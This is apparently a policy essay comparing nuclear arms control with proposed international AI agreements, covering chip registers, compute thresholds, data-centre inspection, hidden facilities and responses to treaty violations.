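The participants thought the most immediate gap was in institutions, because testing, shared norms and understanding between policymakers and developers were lagging behind new uses of AI. Policymakers often don't understand current models well enough to write precise rules, and developers often don't understand how nuclear forces operate. Models can be excellent at one task and unexpectedly bad at a similar one, so a general certificate of safety is nearly worthless. The participants favoured testing models repeatedly for each use, with the people who will operate the system taking part.

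The organisation's report doesn't say how many people held each view, and much of the day concerned AI inside nuclear weapons systems, so the report is better evidence of the participants' general mood than of a settled position. The recommendation to pursue agreements gradually "rather than waiting for a single comprehensive institution" is also closer to nuclear history than the contrast between them suggests. Nobody planned the nonproliferation system as a whole. Governments founded the IAEA, later negotiated the NPT, and organised the nuclear suppliers after India's test exposed a gap.

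The weakness of gradual work, unlike that of grand plans, is that companies and governments can agree to it without changing much. In September 2026 six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on voluntary safety measures that has no formal means of enforcement. A few weeks later, the 400 scientists argued that voluntary commitments were not enough.

Trager's proposal falls between the two. According to a Bulgarian summary of his article, *"Сив списък" за AI като при прането на пари* ("A grey list for AI, as with money laundering"), he wants an international body that would write safety standards and certify countries that put them into law, but would not send its own inspectors into companies. His main model is the Financial Action Task Force, which the G7 countries set up by declaration in 1989. It lists countries with poor controls on money laundering,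 and banks become reluctant to deal with them. About 200 jurisdictions now apply its standards. Trager thinks governments could set up an AI body within months, and that members could then limit trade in AI technology to countries that meet the standards.

Horowitz and Kahn also prefer to learn from ordinary regulators and standards bodies, such as those for aviation, medicines and telecommunications. These have an advantage over the IAEA as models because they govern products that people use every day. The money-laundering list works because nearly every country needs the international banking system. Most countries need American or Chinese AI in much the same way, so similar pressure could work on them. It would affect the United States and China much less, and a list that named either would probably split the body that issued it.

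### What carries over

| Feature of the nuclear system | Does it carry over? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing operators at home | Mostly | It already works with private companies and needs no rival's consent |
| Reporting accidents to other countries | Mostly | A country can report without admitting inspectors |
| Vetting people in sensitive jobs | Mostly | Staff can steal or misuse a model as they can nuclear material |
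| Access in return for restraint | Partly | It lasts only while restricted models are much better than free ones |
| Export controls | Partly | Chips come from few suppliers, but controls mainly buy time |
| A fixed quantity that triggers inspection | Poorly | Better methods keep lowering the compute a model needs |
| Inspecting only countries without the technology | No | The developers that matter are in the leading countries |

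A government can start licensing operators and vetting staff without waiting for a treaty, because these are domestic matters. An American programme checks the reliability of officials who handle nuclear weapons, and Panda wants a similar check on people who operate powerful AI systems in the armed forces. Hassabis's plan also asks laboratories to vet key staff. LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue in a podcast discussion, *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than building international frameworks, as it was with nuclear weapons. Washington could not credibly ask Beijing to accept limits that Washington doesn't impose on American companies.

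Domestic rules don't remove the fear of a rival that has none. The nuclear system dealt with that fear partly by making restraint a small sacrifice. A country that gave up the bomb lost a weapon it would probably never have used, saved a great deal of money and could still have nuclear power stations. Sweden and Switzerland were better off financially. A country that gave up frontier AI would lose income, scientific results and military advantages, and its companies would press it to reverse the decision. Any AI agreement that asks for as much restraint as the NPT would therefore have to offer its members much more in return.

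## Could limits on AI be verified as nuclear limits are?

Governments could probably verify a limit on AI in known data centres, using methods that exist now or might be ready within a few years. Showing that a country has no hidden data centre would be much harder, and it gets harder every year because developers keep finding ways to train equally good models with less computing power. Nuclear inspectors also have trouble finding hidden plants, but the amount of plutonium they treat as significant has stayed the same for decades.

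In *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023), Mauricio Baker made an early case that checking rules on large training runs need not be harder than problems that nuclear arms control had already managed. This would require engineers to find ways to inspect chips without exposing their users' data. It would also require governments to set up a modest inspection system early, so that they could strengthen it when the political will arrived. Each of the strongest nuclear systems replaced a weaker one. Baker found no known major failure in these strongest systems, but they have hardly been tested. No state is known to have tried to build a secret enrichment or reprocessing plant while the Additional Protocol was in force there.

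### What an agreement might limit

An agreement could limit the size of training runs, the number of chips a country has, or what people use AI for. Developers measure a run's size by counting operations, each a single multiplication or addition. Scher and Thiergart (2025), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, use a run's size as a stand-in for danger because researchers don't yet understand AI safety well enough to base a rule on danger.

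There is no agreed size limit for AI training runs. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals for controlling AI internationally. Four would ban training runs above a certain size, but their limits range from 10^24 to 10^27 operations, a factor of a thousand. Plutonium specialists, by comparison, argue about whether a threshold of 8 kilograms should be 4.

The strictest of the four proposals would also monitor groups of more than 16 H100s, chips that Nvidia released in 2022 and that each perform about 10^15 operations a second. At 40 per cent of full speed, 16 of them would take about five years to reach 10^24 operations, the level at which the proposal bans training runs, so the rule on chips helps enforce the rule on training.

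*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) judges that states could already verify that partners in a joint AI project were using the pooled resources as promised. States could not yet verify rules on what data centres compute, but it estimates that they probably could after five years of serious work. Detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would still be hard to verify then, because the weapons move around and armies want to keep them secret.

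Rules limiting what a model can do are also hard to verify. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) points out that nuclear inspectors rely on physical measurements that other experts can check, and that AI has no comparable way to catch harmful behaviour in advance. Inspectors could confirm that a company had run a required safety test, but this would not show that the test measures the right thing, as Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) accept in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*.

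### Chips compared with fissile material

Most of these proposals would control AI through chips, much as nuclear policy controls weapons through fissile material. Chips are the only one of AI's main ingredients that inspectors can count, since algorithms and data are easy to copy.

| | Plutonium | AI chips |
|---|---|---|
| Amount that matters | 8 kg, fixed for decades | Falls every year |
| Who can make it | A state with a reactor and a reprocessing plant | A handful of companies |
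| How inspectors recognise it | Radiation, and particles that are hard to clean up | Serial numbers; chips leave no such particles |
| After use | The bomb consumes it | The same chips can start another run |
| Ageing | Lasts for thousands of years | Newer chips overtake it within about four years |

Chips are easier to control at the production stage because so few companies are involved. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all leading AI chips, and three companies make most of the special memory they need, according to Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026). Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could build a secret factory for such chips today, whereas several countries have built secret enrichment plants. Governments could stop production altogether if monitoring failed. However, China's Huawei has a separate supply chain, which produced about 6 per cent of AI chips in 2025, so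 Beijing would have to let inspectors into it.

Existing AI chips are harder to account for. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million by late 2025, and any agreement would have to start by finding out where they are.

### How many chips does a banned run need?

A simple formula gives the number of chips for a training run:

chips = operations ÷ (operations per second per chip × share of full speed achieved × seconds)

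Take a run of 10^26 operations, which falls between the limits in the proposals. It lasts 90 days, or 7.776 million seconds, on chips that do 10^15 operations a second and achieve 40 per cent of that:

10^26 ÷ (10^15 × 0.4 × 7,776,000) ≈ 32,000 chips

If training methods become three times as efficient in a year, training the same model would take a third of the operations, and so about 10,700 chips, while a significant quantity of plutonium would still be 8 kilograms.

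Both inputs are out of date. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second is an H100 from 2022, and Epoch AI finds that performance per chip has grown by a factor of about 1.6 a year since 2015. At that rate, new chips in late 2026 would be about 6.5 times as fast, so a run would need only about 4,900 of them.

The estimate of threefold gains in efficiency may also be too low. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the computing needed to reach a given standard falls tenfold a year, with an 80 per cent chance that the true figure is between 2 and 50. The table combines these rates with the growth in chip speed.

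| Yearly gain in training efficiency | Chips needed, late 2026 | Late 2027 | Late 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 4,900 | 1,500 | 480 |
| 3 times | 4,900 | 1,000 | 210 |
| 10 times | 4,900 | 310 | 19 |
| 50 times | 4,900 | 61 | Less than 1 |

The bottom right of the table would mean training a model on part of one chip in 2028 that took thousands of chips in 2026, and it is not a forecast. Epoch AI calls the evidence shoddy. It says that much of the gain may come from better data, and that some improvements help mainly in very large runs, which wouldn't help a cheat with few chips. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* estimates an even faster rate for developers who are only trying to match a standard that others have already reached, as a government cheating on an agreement might be. Even at the slowest rate in the table, the number of chips needed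 falls by more than two-thirds in a year.

A fixed limit on training compute gets weaker as training becomes more efficient, even if no one breaks it. If efficiency improves tenfold a year, a training run just under a limit of 10^26 operations in late 2027 would produce a model that would have taken 10^27 a year earlier. To hold models at the late-2026 standard, the parties would have to cut the limit to 10^25 in 2027 and 10^24 in 2028.

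Each cut to the limit would add more places to inspect. Pilz and Heim, cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, estimated in 2023 that the world had between 335 and 1,325 data centres drawing more than 10 megawatts, and 10,000 to 30,000 drawing more than 0.1 megawatts. Inspecting the first group would be about as big a job as the IAEA's, which visited slightly more than 1,300 facilities and other locations that year. The second group is perhaps ten or twenty times larger. Baker roughly calculated in 2023 that inspecting AI chips would cost about as much as nuclear inspection or less, but assumed that the rules covered only very large training runs.

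### Checking the data centres that governments know about

Most nuclear verification methods have a proposed counterpart in AI. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) goes through the IAEA's tools one at a time to look for these counterparts.

| Nuclear method | AI counterpart | Stage in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Accounts of nuclear material | A register of chips by serial number, owner and location | Proposal; researchers have partial estimates from public sources |
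| Inspection of enrichment plants | Inspection of data centres and chip factories | Usable now, if a treaty allowed it |
| Seals and cameras | Cameras, tamper-evident cases for servers, recorders on network cables | Cameras exist; the rest is at the design stage |
| Satellite images | Images of cooling equipment, records of power use | Works for large sites; software to sort the images is a prototype |
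| Warhead checks that hide the design | Proofs about a training run that hide the model | Some chips have useful features; nobody has built the whole system |

A register of chips would be fairly easy to check. Inspectors would pick serial numbers at random and ask to see those chips. If a data centre declared 100,000 chips but had secretly moved 1,000 elsewhere, checking 230 would give a 90 per cent chance of picking at least one that was missing (1 − 0.99^230 ≈ 0.90). Inspectors would have to come at short notice so that the operator had no time to bring chips back.

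*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) rates ordinary inspections as deployable now, but stricter ones, in which inspectors also take sample chips apart and watch continuously for deception, as not yet feasible. Governments could practise on exported chips first. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) lists two relatively established methods: remote video inspection, and comparing a buyer's declared use of computing power with its line of business. Auditing how much computing power cloud companies sell to each customer would be new. Starting with exports fits Baker's advice to begin with a modest system, though a buyer who wants American chips has a reason to cooperate that a rival power may lack.

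Counting AI chips doesn't show what they are used for. Missile treaties offer one model for checking this. At three missile factories, American or Soviet monitors lived next to the other side's plant and checked what left through the gate, without going inside. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes similar monitoring for data centres, using devices that record all traffic between a centre's machines and the outside world. Someone would still have to check the recordings against the rules.

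Another answer resembles nuclear accounting. Inspectors would use sensors to measure a data centre's power use, estimate how much computing it had done, and compare that with the runs the operator had declared. A large gap would be like missing plutonium. But 100,000 H100s running at 40 per cent of full speed do about 1.3 × 10^27 operations a year. If the operator declared 40 per cent but achieved 45, the undeclared computing would be about 1.6 × 10^26 operations, enough for a banned run. Small measurement errors cause the same problem for inspectors at large reprocessing plants. Baker and colleagues list estimating how hard a cluster can work as an unsolved problem.

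One proposal has six separate layers of checks, so that a cheat would have to defeat all of them: security features inside chips, recorders on networks, sensors such as power meters, protection for whistleblowers, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. States could fairly quickly set up the layers that rely on people, but how well these work depends on how many people know about the cheating and how loyal those people are. Cheats could probably get round the hardware layers until engineers had done much more work on them.

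Harack and colleagues are more hopeful about hardware outside the chip. They think engineers might build and install simple monitoring devices after as little as several months of concentrated effort. New features inside chips would take years, and inspectors can't examine the whole of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Several months seems plausible for the devices, but getting Washington and Beijing to accept each other's devices in their best data centres would surely take longer.

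Baker and colleagues do not cover smaller projects, because they consider only those that use thousands of chips for several months. Epoch AI's best guess is that a run that fit this description in late 2026 would no longer fit it a year later.

### Inspection that gives away secrets

Coe and Vaynman (2020) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that arms control is scarce because monitoring must reveal enough to show that a state is complying, but not so much that it endangers the state's security. Often no level of monitoring does both. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe (2023) add that a technology needs more monitoring when its civilian and military uses are hard to tell apart, and that it also matters how much armies and the civilian economy both depend on it. Limits on AI seem hard to verify on both counts, since the same chips can run chatbots or military systems.

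The main risk in inspecting a data centre is that someone could steal the model. A spy who copies a model's weights has the whole model, whereas an inspector who learns the layout of an enrichment plant still has no uranium. Inspection could also expose valuable code and training data, as well as any military work done on the same machines. Revealing the data centre's location matters least, since the largest sites are already visible from space. Baker notes that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapons were based.

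Nuclear inspectors have dealt with milder forms of this problem. Host countries escort them and check their equipment. Under one missile treaty, soft covers hid the shape of the warheads during inspections. The IAEA has said that nobody has ever substantiated a leak of the confidential information it holds.

For AI, Harack and colleagues propose a digital version of the covered warhead. It would work roughly as follows:

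1. While a company trains a model, its machines calculate short strings, called cryptographic commitments, from the code, the data and the model. A string doesn't reveal what went into it, but changing the contents would change the string. The foreign government gets only the strings.
2. Later, the company sends encrypted copies of the originals to a neutral data centre that both governments have built and guard together.
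3. Computers there calculate the strings again. If they match, the company has handed over the real code, data and model.
4. The computers run the foreign government's tests, for example by repeating part of the training, and release only the results.

In principle, the foreign government learns only whether the company kept the rules. Some leading chips already have features that could produce trustworthy strings, and network recorders could produce them for other chips. The full system does not exist, and its design has weak points. The neutral data centre would hold both countries' best models, making it an exceptionally attractive target for hackers. The tests could also be used to steal information about a model. A simple pass or fail reveals very little, but thousands of detailed results might reveal a lot.

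Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, argues that tools like these could make rules on AI credible without forcing states or companies to expose their secrets. That is believable for commercial training, where the owner loses little if the scheme works, but much less so for military systems, whose very existence may be secret. Harack and colleagues therefore advise governments to keep AI data centres away from sensitive military equipment. This would cost little now and make later inspections easier to accept, but it doesn't help once an army rents space in an ordinary data centre.

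### Hidden data centres

Koopmanschap and Barten found that proposals for AI agreements say more about stopping cheating in monitored data centres than about finding unmonitored ones. The IAEA had the same weakness before the discovery of Iraq's secret nuclear programme. Baker partly attributes this to negotiators, who expected intelligence agencies to find and report secret plants and thought it too hard for most states to build a complete secret programme.

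A data centre is recognisable from above mainly by its cooling equipment. One that draws 10 megawatts, enough for about 10,000 H100 chips, needs an array of large cooling towers, which is unusual on a fairly small building. At 1 megawatt it can use the same kind of chillers as a hospital or a hotel. At 0.1 megawatts it fits in a 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning. In a test, an experimental program that searches satellite images found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four of the smaller ones.

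The 10-megawatt threshold is based on that study alone, and intelligence agencies can probably do better. The study also didn't cover sites that someone had tried to hide. Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out that active concealment could hide facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

Newer chips make the line less reassuring, because they use less power for the same computation and so need less of the cooling equipment that satellites can see. Epoch AI finds that leading chips become about 40 per cent more energy-efficient each year. The 90-day run of 10^26 operations that needed about 32 megawatts with H100s would need about 8 with late-2026 chips, which is below the line. Spread over a year, it would need about 2.

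Electricity records have a similar limit. A site drawing 0.1 megawatts is one of millions of medium-sized commercial customers, so searching for it would produce many false alarms, as searches for rare things do. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) considers another hiding place, but finds it unclear whether anyone could build underwater data centres big enough to train a frontier model.

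Enough AI chips could be hidden to carry out large training runs. Epoch AI counted 20.2 million AI chips and traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. Epoch AI also estimates that smugglers had brought computing power equal to between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100s into China by the end of 2025. The middle estimate, 660,000, would be enough for about 20 simultaneous training runs of 10^26 operations, each taking 90 days.

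If inspectors tracked every new chip from the factory, they would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began. Any chips they missed would then age. The median time from a leading chip's release to the last frontier model trained on it is 3.9 years. But old chips still work, and each gain in training efficiency makes them more useful to someone who only wants to match last year's models.

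### Split training runs and released models

A cheat could also divide a run among many small sites. Harack and colleagues deliberately assume that developers will be able to do this with little loss of efficiency, so inspectors can't look only at big data centres. The 8-megawatt run in late 2026 could be spread over about 84 sites of 0.1 megawatts each. Five of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed would restrict how fast groups of chips can exchange data, to make split runs slower. Eighty-four sites would also need more staff, leases and deliveries than one, and any of these could expose the run.

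None of these methods can control models that are already public. Inspectors can check that a country's plutonium is where it should be, but nobody can prove that no other copies of a file exist. A limit on training also does little to stop people improving a model they have downloaded. To address this, the strictest proposal includes a separate limit of 10^23 operations for further training, a total that 32 H100s could reach in 90 days.

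Copying a stronger model's skills into a smaller one also takes little computing power. In an early case, developers made a smaller version of the language model BERT that kept 97 per cent of its capabilities for 3 per cent of the computing power, according to Epoch AI. An agreement could still keep new, more capable models from joining those already in circulation, but only if it controlled their release as well as their training.

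### What could states do about a violation?

Most of this research covers only how to detect violations. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) left the response to a violation for future work, as did Koopmanschap and Barten two years later. The nuclear record on responding to violations is not encouraging. Inspectors found that North Korea had made a false declaration, but the country still built a bomb. The United States accused Russia of secretly testing a missile banned by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty, and the dispute ended when the United States left the treaty.

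Governments that suspect a violation could begin as they do in nuclear cases, by asking for an explanation and then demanding access to the site. Baker and colleagues note that governments could treat a refusal as a sign of guilt, as they can in nuclear cases. They could then withhold chips, spare parts and cloud computing.

Some proposals would enforce limits through the chips themselves, which would stop working unless someone renewed their licences. This would make enforcement quick, but would also give whoever issues the licences enormous power. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any such action. Even then, neither China nor the United States would be likely to run its economy on chips that foreigners could help switch off.

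Catching a violation early matters more for AI than for uranium. A state can later ship out or dilute uranium under inspection, but a developer can quickly copy a trained model, and no inspector could verify that the copies were gone. Monthly inspections would catch a 90-day training run with at least two months left, but a cheat with three times as many chips would finish in 30 days, possibly before the next inspection. This is a good argument for requiring permission before a large run starts, which four of the eight proposals do, and for limiting how many chips anyone can gather outside inspectors' view.

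If the violator were a small country, the leading powers could cut off its chip supply. If it were the United States or China, the most credible response would probably be for the other to resume its own training. Detection would then be useful mainly as an early warning, and its value would depend on how many weeks were left in the violator's training run.
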